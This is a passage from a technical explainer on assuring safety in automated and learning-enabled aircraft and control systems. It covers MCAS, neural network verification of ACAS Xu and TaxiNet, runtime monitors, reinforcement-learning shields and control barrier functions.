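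Auto GCAS moves the aircraft far more violently than MCAS, but it is designed to reach a definite safe result and then give up control. The direction of the movement also matters. If Auto GCAS activates by mistake in level flight with correct data about the aircraft's orientation, the aircraft climbs, whereas MCAS activated by mistake soon after take-off and pushed the aircraft towards the ground.

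Pilots could interrupt MCAS, but not by pulling back on the control column, the most natural response. On earlier 737s, pulling back stopped the automatic system from trimming the nose down. Boeing disabled this cutout for MCAS because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back. To stop it for good, the crew had to recognise the problem and turn off the tail's electric motor. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training, so the Lion Air crew had to work this out without knowing that the function existed. F-16 pilots, by contrast, receive a briefing on what Auto GCAS does.

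In effect, Boeing relied on the pilots as the backup controller for a faulty automatic function, with poor evidence that they could do the job. The NTSB (2019) examined the assumptions behind the aircraft's safety assessment and found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to unwanted MCAS movements in a simulator without the other alarms that a failed sensor would cause. In the real flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall and the instruments showed conflicting speeds while the nose kept dropping. The House committee also reported that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic.

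The US Federal Aviation Administration allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after changes to the software and to pilot training. The software now compares both sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can't move the tail further than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the column.

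## Aircraft neural networks tested and verified before use: ACAS Xu and TaxiNet

Engineers cannot verify in advance what the human pilot protected by Auto GCAS will do, but a trained neural network is a fixed calculation, so they can try to establish what it will do before it controls an aircraft. Two aviation systems, ACAS Xu and TaxiNet, have become standard test cases. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for drones, and an early prototype used small neural networks to choose its advice. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system, uses a camera to steer an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. Each ACAS Xu network takes five numbers as input, so engineers can write down exactly which situations a requirement covers. Even stating a requirement is difficult for TaxiNet because its input is an image.

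### Proving a property for every input in a range

An ACAS Xu network takes five inputs that describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder: the intruder's distance, direction and relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The prototype had 45 networks and chose among them based on the previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft would lose vertical separation.

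One requirement is that the network should advise a strong right turn if the intruder is near and approaching from the left. Testing can check this for a million encounters, but infinitely many fit that description. A verifier is a program that tries either to prove that the network meets the requirement in all of them or to find an input for which it doesn't.

This is possible because the networks consist of units called ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive ("on") or zero if it is not ("off"). Once the verifier fixes which units are on or off, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check over a range of inputs.

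For example, take a network with one input x, between −1 and 3, and two units:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, x − 1), with output y = a − 2b.

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1. A rough check that uses only the range of each unit shows that y is at most 3, since a is at most 3 and b is at least 0. That doesn't prove the requirement, so the verifier splits on whether b is off or on. If b is off, x is at most 1, so a and y are at most 1. If b is on, x is at least 1, so a must be on too, and y = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x, which is at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so the requirement holds. If the requirement had been y ≤ 0.9, the same search would have found x = 1 as a counterexample.

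Each unit can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a verifier succeeds only if it can rule out nearly all of them without checking each one. In the example, knowing that b was on determined the state of a, so there was no need to split on a.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made this practical for ACAS Xu. The program adapts the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear problems that is unrelated to the Simplex architecture. It first solves the linear conditions while ignoring the rule that ties each unit's output to its input, then repairs the units that break the rule. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only when repeated repairs fail. The paper also proves that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

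They checked ten properties of the 45 networks, each of which had 300 ReLUs, but tried six of the properties on only one network each. Seven properties held wherever the program finished. The program ran out of time on one property and found counterexamples to the other two. The slowest completed proof took about 50 hours. One of the properties with counterexamples was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. A counterexample gives engineers a specific encounter to examine, but it does not mean that the aircraft would collide.

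### Where verifiers stand now

Many newer verifiers first calculate bounds on every unit over the whole input range, then split only the units that could still be either on or off. One of them, α,β-CROWN, is now available through commercial engineering software. Proving ACAS Xu properties was a research result in 2017, and engineers can now learn to do it from a worked example in MathWorks' manual, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

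An annual competition, VNN-COMP, measures progress in neural network verification. Its seventh round took place in Lisbon in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as an objective comparison of speed and scalability. The organisers run every tool themselves on standard hardware, with networks and specifications in standard formats. In the previous round, eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Teams had to fix their tools' settings before the final test sets became public, which limits how much they can tune the tools to those tests.

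A competition like this measures how quickly tools can determine whether a neural network satisfies specified properties. It can't show whether satisfying those properties is enough to make an aircraft safe.

### Why correct advice can still end in a collision

During an encounter between two aircraft, the network makes a long series of decisions, and each one changes the situation for the next. Suppose an intruder is straight ahead. Turning left or right would avoid it, so a verifier might correctly prove that the network always advises a turn. But a network that alternated between left and right would satisfy that property at every step and still fly the drone almost straight into the intruder.

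*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out that verifying inputs and outputs is not enough for a network that controls something. The analysis has to be closed-loop, including the aircraft's response and the network's next decision. One method starts with a set of possible encounters and uses a verifier to find every advisory the network could give in them. It then calculates all the positions the aircraft could reach, and repeats. Uncertainty about the aircraft's motion enlarges the set at each step, so the calculation may be too rough to prove that a safe system is safe.

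Closed-loop studies of collision avoidance have given mixed results. In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer proved that some networks inspired by ACAS X, the family to which ACAS Xu belongs, were safe if the aircraft's motion stayed within assumed limits. When they relaxed the limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran studied the ACAS Xu prototype networks and found encounters that ended in collisions, even though they assumed that the sensors were perfect, the drone followed every advisory immediately, and the intruder flew in a straight line. By then, researchers had been proving properties of these networks' single outputs for five years.

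### Searching for TaxiNet's failures in a simulator

TaxiNet has a camera on the aircraft's right wing. A neural network uses each image to estimate the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance left or right of the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between its heading and the centreline). A conventional controller uses these two estimates to steer. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

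Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet by falsification, an automated search for conditions that make a system break its specification. Their toolkit, VerifAI, varied the time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position and angle, then ran the complete system for 30 seconds in the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers in advance which images it had trained the network on, so they could not target known gaps in its training data.

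The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course, so the researchers relaxed the requirement. The aircraft now had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in the first ten seconds and then stay within that distance. It met this requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%.

VerifAI recorded the conditions of every run, so the researchers could look for causes of failure. TaxiNet worked well in the late morning but consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. The aircraft also veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses and the markings disappear.

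Dark clouds made the system worse at 8 am, but at 2 pm it did better under them than under a clear sky. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow appears in the image shortly after noon and is much fainter in cloudy weather. When they repeated the clear-sky runs with shadows turned off in the simulator, the erratic afternoon performance disappeared. In another experiment, they gave the controller the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate. The system then met the requirement in all the cases where it had previously failed, so those failures were due entirely to the network's estimates.

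They then retrained the network on new images from the simulator, using training sets the same size as the original. The table compares the results.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---:|---:|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Randomly varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the intersection and runway start | 86% | 0.5% |

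Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. The extra images of the intersection helped, but the aircraft still typically strayed several metres from the line there, and the network did worse on the rest of the runway. The researchers also took the network trained on randomly varied images and trained it further with more images of the intersection, but its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. Correcting one failure can therefore cause others, so a retrained network needs a full set of new tests.

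Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is too high for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a prototype never meant for deployment. The percentages also depend on the chosen mix of test conditions, which included starting the aircraft much further from the line than normal. The list of causes is more useful than the percentages because it includes a shadow on the runway, an ordinary event that a developer might never think to test.

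### A failure that 400 simulations missed

Julian and colleagues built a much smaller network for the same kind of task. It had 32 ReLUs and took images shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels as input, which made it easier to analyse. They ran 400 random simulations in four kinds of cloud cover. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline.

They then searched for a sequence of small image changes that would drive the aircraft more than 10 metres off the line. An image can be altered in too many ways for random search to work, so they used a verifier to find the change to each image that would move the steering command furthest without altering any pixel by more than a set amount. A learning program chose the direction and size of the disturbance at each step.

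When each pixel could change by 4% of the full brightness range, constantly pushing the steering one way forced the aircraft off the taxiway. At 3.5%, the search found a less obvious way to do this, by turning the aircraft right and then sharply left. At 2.7%, it found no failure, though this does not prove that none exists. Random changes of up to 3.5% never moved the aircraft more than 5 metres from the line, even though the researchers tried 5,000 at each step and used the worst.

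The changes that caused the failures darkened the lines at the taxiway's edge and were most effective as the aircraft crossed gaps in the dashed centreline. Real disturbances are unlikely to be so precisely chosen, so these results do not give a crash rate. However, they show that a network can pass hundreds of ordinary tests and still depend on a few faint markings.

### What the camera network has to get right

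Proving TaxiNet safe by showing that its estimate is always close to the aircraft's true position would require a mathematical definition of every image the camera could take from each position, with all the possible light, rain, tyre marks and shadows. Nobody has such a definition, which is why developers train a network on labelled examples.

A common substitute is local robustness, which means that small changes to the pixels of a particular image do not change the output much. A verifier can check this only around images that have already been collected. The check also does not cover a shadow moving across the runway, which changes many pixels by a large amount.

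In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) remove the camera and the network from the analysis and model only the controller and the aircraft's motion, so they don't need to describe images. They then calculate which estimates the controller could receive without the aircraft leaving the taxiway, defined as moving more than 8 metres from the centreline, or turning more than 35 degrees away from the centreline. The result is the weakest assumption about perception that keeps the system safe, which means that a network is good enough if and only if it satisfies the assumption.

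In the simplest version of the model, the aircraft can be in the left, middle or right part of the taxiway, and its heading can be left, straight or right. If it is on the right and heading right, only a left turn is safe. The controller turns left in response to three of the nine possible estimates: "right, heading right", "right, heading straight" and "middle, heading right". All three are therefore acceptable, although only one is true. It is easier for a network to give acceptable estimates than perfectly accurate ones, and developers can test whether it does so using images labelled with the aircraft's true position.

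The true position is unknown during operation, since the network is used to estimate it. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore derive a second assumption that refers only to the sequence of estimates, and use it as a monitor that aborts the run if the next estimate would no longer guarantee safety. They used a model checker, which explores every possible behaviour of a model, to confirm that the monitored system never breaks either safety requirement, however inaccurate the network's estimates are.

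This guarantee depends heavily on the model, in which the aircraft responds to each command in exactly one way. The monitor can therefore calculate the true position from the starting point and the commands since then. Wind or a slippery surface could make that calculation wrong. The guarantee also assumes that aborting is safe, which is reasonable for a taxiing aircraft because it can stop, but not for one in flight.

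Another drawback is that the monitor often aborts. In one version of the model, based on the network's results on 11,108 images, the network correctly identified which part of the taxiway the aircraft was in 96% of the time when it was in the middle, but only 32% or 60% of the time when it was to one side, depending on the side. The probability that the monitor would abort approached 1 as runs grew longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. An aircraft kept perfectly safe this way would often stop before reaching the end of the taxiway.

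### Guarding TaxiNet with other sensors

According to Collins Aerospace's account of the project, civil aviation normally requires engineers to specify and verify a component's behaviour completely before use. They must also show that software contains no unintended functions. For ordinary code, they can trace each part to a requirement and investigate any part that the tests never run, but they cannot trace a single weight in a neural network to a requirement.

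Collins and its partners therefore put a runtime assurance system around Boeing's taxiing network. Cofer (2020) describes it in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*. The network continued to steer, while separate monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline by conventional methods:

- The GPS monitor calculated the sideways movement from the aircraft's measured velocity. It was the preferred source.
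- The computer vision monitor found the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It took over if GPS was unavailable or had the larger error, and its estimate also corrected the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor worked from measured accelerations, starting from the last good estimate. It was for periods when both of the others were unavailable.

A fourth monitor checked whether the camera image resembled the network's training data, to help decide when the network could resume normal operation after an intervention.

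A monitor selector continually chose the position estimate with the highest confidence. A second component, the contingency manager, used that estimate to issue one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. It could intervene if the aircraft or its predicted stopping point was too far from the centreline. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft did not have to stop for every brief error. The researchers generated the selector and the contingency manager automatically from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness, and used another tool to verify that the components' stated guarantees were consistent with one another.

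To create a defect, they trained one version of the network only on morning images and ran it at 4 pm, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Without the monitors, the first version behaved unsafely. With them, the system slowed or halted the aircraft and kept it safe. Cofer presents these as demonstrations and does not report the number of runs or a failure rate, so they show that the design can work but not how reliably.

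Using several kinds of sensor reduces the risk of a common-cause failure. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu consider a camera partly blocked by dirt or an insect. This could mislead both the network and a vision monitor that uses the same camera, but it would not affect GPS. The separate estimates help only if their confidence figures accurately reflect their errors, because the selector relies on those figures to choose between them.

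One reason to use GPS for the monitor but not for steering is that the monitor can work with a rougher estimate. It only has to keep the aircraft on the runway, while Boeing wanted the steering to be accurate to 1.5 metres. Not every task allows a rougher monitor, though, and Cofer raises the general problem of whether engineers can always build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network itself.

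### Allowing for a known rate of perception errors

A monitor can also account for how often the network is wrong, instead of adding other sensors. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, do this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single estimate with a set of plausible ones. They test the network on images it was not trained on and measure how much probability it assigns to the known true position. They use these results to choose a threshold for including a position in the set. If new images come from the same distribution, the set will contain the true position with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%.

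The researchers combined these sets with a shield, a safety filter computed from a specification and a model. The shield lets the aircraft go straight, left or right only if that action is acceptable for every position in the set. An action is acceptable if, with the best possible steering afterwards, the chance of failure over the next five steps does not exceed a limit λ. For example, if the set contains both "middle" and "far right", the shield blocks a right turn that is acceptable only from the middle.

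A test of the method used a simulated wheeled robot in place of the aircraft, with 5,500 camera images and 15 possible combinations of position and heading. Accounting for perception errors generally reduced the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far, compared with a shield that relied on the network's single best estimate.

The 95% applies to each image separately. If errors were independent, the chance that all the sets in a 30-step run contained the true position would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. At 99.5% per image, it would be 86%. A set that misses the true position does not necessarily cause a failure, because the chosen action may still be safe, but the per-image figure is not a 95% guarantee for the whole run.

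Scarbro and colleagues do prove a limit for a whole run, but only for a system with perfect perception that starts safely and always has a permitted action. The probability of failure within n steps is then at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

With λ = 0.1, the strictest setting in the experiments, the upper bound on the aircraft's probability of failure over 30 steps is about 96%. The true probability may be far lower, but a bound this high is of little practical use. A corresponding guarantee for imperfect perception is left to future work.

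The guarantee about each image can also fail if conditions change. A threshold set with morning images may not work in the afternoon, and the shield changes where the aircraft goes and therefore which images the camera takes. The researchers suggest collecting new images with the shield running and repeating the calibration, but they have not yet tested whether this would establish the guarantee they want.

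Choosing a higher probability for each image makes the sets larger, so it is harder to find an action that is safe for every position in the set. When there is none, the shield permits nothing and the run ends with the aircraft stuck. At 95%, the system completed its run more often than the one that used only the single best estimate. At 99% and 99.5%, it failed less often but got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs.

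## Shields for reinforcement learning

Shields are the clearest case of correctness by construction, because a computer derives the whole filter from a specification and a model of the environment. Most research on shields concerns reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that Miller and colleagues used to train their switching rule. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earn as much reward as possible.

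Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, and on a real machine some errors are unacceptable. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent trained with penalties for unsafe actions may still choose one. A shield blocks unsafe actions during and after training.

### From a written requirement to an automaton

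*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains shielding with the example of a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save energy, although nobody knows in advance how the heater's energy use depends on the water level.

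The engineer writes these rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The rule for closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed)).

G means "at every moment", X means "one step later", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if the first part is true, so is the second". With one-second steps, the formula means that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must also be closed two and three seconds from now.

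An algorithm then translates the rules into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. The automaton tracks events and enters an error state when one breaks a rule. To check the valve rules, it only needs to record the current setting and how much longer the valve must keep it. A second automaton, called the abstraction, describes which water levels can follow each water level. It leaves out the heater because energy use doesn't affect whether the tank overflows.

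### Solving the game by hand

Combining the two automata produces a game with 602 states, each consisting of the water level, the valve setting and any remaining wait. The system chooses the valve setting, and its opponent, the environment, chooses any flow within the stated limits. A state is dangerous if the environment can force a violation from there whatever the system does. The algorithm finds these states by working backwards.

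An example is a nearly empty tank, with the level measured in whole litres. If the tank holds 1 litre and the valve must stay closed for another second, users may draw the last litre, so this state is dangerous. If the tank holds 2 litres and the valve must stay closed for two more seconds, the level may drop to 1 litre with a second still to wait. The first step marked that state as dangerous, so the 2-litre state is dangerous too. Closing the valve at 3 litres could lead to the 2-litre state within a second, so the shield blocks that action. Closing it at 4 litres is safe, because the level can fall no lower than 1 litre before the valve may open again.

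An open valve can add 2 litres a second, so opening it at 94 litres could bring the level to 100 before the valve may close, while opening it at 93 could bring it only to 99. The shield therefore lets the agent close the valve only at 4 litres or more and open it only at 93 or less. These are the same limits that Alshiekh and colleagues report, and nobody had to work them out by hand and program them in.

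The algorithm repeats the backward step until it finds no more dangerous states. The remaining states are the winning region, which is the safe set for this game. Könighofer and colleagues note that the computing time is proportional to the size of the game. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, in that it blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation.

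Sometimes the backward steps remove every state, and the engineer learns before building anything that no controller can meet the specification. Suppose the tank held only 7 litres. At 1 litre with the valve closed, keeping it closed could empty the tank, while opening it for three seconds could add 6 litres and fill it. That state is dangerous, so a closed valve at 2 litres is dangerous as well, and further steps eventually remove all the remaining states.

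### Before or after the agent's choice

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. This leaves every choice to the agent, but it requires a learning algorithm that can accept such a list. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. It works with almost any agent, including one that has finished training.

When a shield replaces an action, the designer must decide what the agent should learn from the replacement. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalizing the rejected action or giving it the reward that the replacement earned. In either case, the shield has to stay on after training because the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

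Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari submarine game *Seaquest* and the water tank. Where they report how long a shield took to compute, the time was two seconds or less. In the grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured areas without hitting the walls or, in one version, a moving opponent. Only the unshielded robots incurred penalties overall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing when training ended. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented all violations of two surfacing rules and did not change the agent's performance.

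The lack of violations mostly confirms the theorem, since the models of the grid worlds were exact. The effect on learning is more informative because it does not follow from the theorem. Shielded agents tended to learn faster in the grid worlds, the car simulation and the water tank, partly because they spent no time exploring unsafe states. An agent can also learn about several actions from one correction, up to four if it submits a ranked list of three.

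### Looking a few steps ahead in Atari games

Atari games are harder to shield because complete models of them are not available. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games and checked six leading agents against them. All six agents violated 24 of the properties. Only four were satisfied by all six, and agents acting at random also satisfied those four more than half the time.

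The longer preprint of the same study covers 43 properties and seven agents. In only 72 of the 301 combinations did an agent satisfy the property in all 30 test runs. Some of the failures were easy to avoid. In *Assault*, a gun overheats if the player fires too often, which the player can always prevent by not firing, yet every agent let it overheat. The agents had trained for a high average score, which an agent can achieve despite mistakes that are rare or lose few points.

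Before each move, the shield runs the game's emulator a few steps ahead and picks the agent's highest-ranked action that can still lead to a safe sequence of moves. Looking three steps ahead was enough to fix all the violations classed as simple. However, the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, and 18 actions give about 1.9 million sequences of five moves. The shield saves time by trying the agent's own plan first.

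Even with five steps of look-ahead, one agent still violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, and another violated 21. In *Bowling*, for example, a bad throw can take hundreds of frames to miss the pins, so the violation becomes unavoidable long before a short look-ahead can detect it. Unlike the backup manoeuvres described earlier, these short sequences need not end in a permanently safe state, so the shield guarantees only that it will find a safe sequence of the chosen length if one exists; otherwise, it lets the agent's original action through.

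### Accepting a small risk

A shield that treats the environment as an opponent gives a one-in-a-million gust of wind the same weight as a daily breeze. Such a shield may therefore block most useful actions, or may not exist. Probabilistic shields instead use a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that gives the probability of each outcome of an action.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, calculate the risk of each action, meaning the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows an action if

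δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (lowest risk available in this state),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Setting δ to 1 leaves only the safest actions, while 0 allows everything. At 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the lowest available risk, so if the safest action carries a 2% risk, it may choose one with 4%. Because the limit is relative, the agent always has something it can do, even where every option is risky.

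Könighofer and colleagues describe another version, which allows an action if the risk of a violation within a fixed number of steps can be kept below a limit ε. They tested it on a simulated drone that had to deliver a package while avoiding buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind would blow it off course. The shields calculated the risk over the next 20 steps. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap. With ε = 0, it flew all the way round a building. With ε at 3% or 5%, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly farther from them. It also learned faster and earned more reward at these limits than with no shield or with ε = 0.

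Like the conformal shield for TaxiNet, a shield that limits the risk of each decision does not limit the risk of the whole run. Suppose the total risk must stay within 10%, and at each of four moves an agent can choose a safe action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. The shield allows the risky action every time because the agent could choose only safe actions afterward, so the total risk can reach 34%.

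Shields could track past risks to prevent this, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can always guarantee a limit on total risk without interfering with some safe policies. For example, a coin toss might lead to one of two rooms, each with a safe button and a button that causes a disaster, with a permitted risk of 50%. An agent that would press the bad button in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but an agent that would press it in both is certain to cause a disaster. The shield observes only one outcome of the toss, so it can't distinguish these agents. To guarantee the limit, it has to block the bad button in at least one room, which interferes with the safe policy of pressing it only in that room.

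Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that allow as many safe policies as possible without exceeding the limit. The shields gradually permit more actions as they process records of past behaviour, and in the experiments they blocked much less than other designs with the same guarantee. However, they can need a very large number of records.

All these calculations also depend on the probabilities in the model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by learning models from data, with a range for each probability. The shield can then assume the worst value in each range. If no action is safe enough, the shield allows the safest one and any that are nearly as safe.

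### When the state is uncertain

If the sensors reveal only part of the state, a shield can allow an action only if that action is safe in every state the system might be in. Suppose the gauge on the water tank could be wrong by 2 litres either way. A simple shield would then have to block closing the valve at readings below 6 litres instead of 4, and opening it at readings above 91 instead of 93.

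Such a shield still guarantees safety if the sensor model is correct, but it may intervene unnecessarily. Könighofer and colleagues explain that finding the best policy with incomplete observations is very hard, and in general no algorithm can do it. Researchers therefore settle for shields that allow only some of the safe actions. The conformal shield for TaxiNet gives an even weaker guarantee, because its set of possible positions includes the true one only with a chosen probability.

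### What a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. If a system violates a safety property, there is a definite moment by which the violation has occurred. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property, because however long the drone has been flying, it might still arrive. Adding a 30-minute deadline turns it into a safety property.

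In 2000, Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Halting a program can't make a good event happen. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied edit automata, monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones, and showed that these can enforce more properties. A post-posed shield resembles an edit automaton because it can open the valve when the agent chose to close it.

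Most shields protect liveness only indirectly, by blocking actions that would make the goal impossible to reach. Könighofer and colleagues describe a shield that stops a drone from draining its battery before it reaches its destination. The drone can still circle until the shield sends it to recharge, then circle again, and never arrive. Ruling this out requires an assumption about the agent, for instance that it sometimes explores at random and so eventually reaches the destination.

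### When the environment breaks the assumptions

The guarantee for the water tank holds only while the flows stay within the stated limits. If a pipe bursts and the tank loses 5 litres a second, the abstraction no longer describes the tank and the guarantee no longer applies. The algorithm counts such cases as wins for the system, because the system has to succeed only in environments that fit the abstraction.

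In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues try to repair the specification while the system is running. GR(1) is a restricted form of temporal logic, and computers can produce shields from it much faster than from the full language. Engineers using GR(1) must also state their assumptions about the environment explicitly, so a program can check them during operation.

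One of their examples is a pump in a mine. It must run when the water is high but must be off when there is methane, because running it could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules.

When the checker detects this, the repair program first weakens the assumption to allow what has just happened. It then tests whether any controller could still satisfy all the rules. None can, so it also weakens a rule, which now requires the pump to run when the water is high and there is no methane. It then computes a new shield. The table shows the results after 200,000 training steps, averaged over ten repetitions for the learning agents. Success means meeting the repaired rules, and rewards closer to zero are better.

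| Controller | Success in training | Success after the assumption failed | Reward after the assumption failed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Agent with a fixed shield for both rules | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Fixed controller from the repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| Agent with the adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |

The adaptive shield worked as designed and reduced reward only slightly. However, its perfect score is for a weaker set of rules, which allows the mine to flood while methane is present. That priority is probably right, but it depends on a human judgement that an explosion is worse than a flood. Logically, weakening the methane rule instead would have been an equally valid repair.

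Repair can also come too late. In a modified *Seaquest*, the submarine normally used one unit of oxygen per step, but the rate doubled once 48 units were left. The adaptive shield kept the rule against running out of oxygen and dropped the requirement to reach divers at two of the depths. It never let the oxygen run out, while shields based on the old rate failed.

The timing was favourable, though. The submarine rises 4 units of depth per step, so it needs 23 steps to surface from the maximum depth of 92. That takes 46 units of oxygen at the doubled rate, just under the 48 it had. The original shield would have let it stay at the bottom until it had about 24 units left. If the rate had doubled then, no repair could have got it to the surface before its oxygen ran out.

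### Drawbacks and replies

Könighofer and colleagues concede that shields, like all formal methods, depend on their model. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that some model is needed to tell which actions are unsafe in which states.

A second objection is that shields can slow learning, because an agent may need to visit unsafe states to learn its task. A post-posed shield can also obscure which action produced the reward. Könighofer and colleagues suggest replacing an unsafe action with a similar one and crediting the reward to the action the system carried out. A probabilistic shield can also start with a strict limit and relax it as the agent improves. These remedies help, but they don't guarantee that shielded learning will be faster.

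The most practical obstacle is the size of the models. The main remedy is to leave out everything irrelevant to safety, such as the temperature or a drone's destination. In experiments by Jansen and colleagues, this made the models at least ten billion times smaller. The best current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but Könighofer and colleagues warn that real applications may need far more. Researchers first tried shielded learning on computer games and have only recently begun to apply it to robots and autonomous driving.

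## Filters that correct commands: spacecraft docking

The water tank's shield could only open or close a valve, but a brake or thruster can apply any force up to its maximum. If a command is slightly too strong, a filter can weaken it slightly, whereas Simplex would hand control to a backup controller. This design, called an active set invariance filter, uses a measure of safety called a control barrier function to limit how fast the system may approach the edge of its safe set. Spacecraft docking is a natural test for it because one spacecraft has to come very close to another without hitting it.

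### The barrier condition

Let h be a function that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the car and the wall, h is −2x₁ − x₂². The filter requires at every moment that

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, h never drops below h(0)e^(−αt), its starting value multiplied by a factor that shrinks but never reaches zero. The system therefore stays in the safe set.

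Many commands may satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one nearest to the primary controller's command, u_des:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖², subject to dh/dt + αh ≥ 0 and the limits of the motors or brakes.

In most vehicle models, the command enters the equations of motion linearly, so the calculation is a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation that a computer can solve within each control cycle. Each further safety requirement adds one condition.

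The car's position changes at the rate x₂ and its speed at the rate u, which can be anything from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration). This makes dh/dt equal to −2x₂ − 2x₂u. With α = 1, the condition becomes

u ≤ −1 + h/(2x₂).

The table shows what the filter does to a command for full acceleration when the car is eight metres from the wall.

| Speed | h | Upper limit on u | Command after the filter |
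|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2 m/s | 12 | 2 | Full acceleration |
| 3 m/s | 7 | 0.17 | Acceleration of 0.17 m/s² |
| 3.5 m/s | 3.75 | −0.46 | Braking at 0.46 m/s² |
| 4 m/s | 0 | −1 | Full braking |

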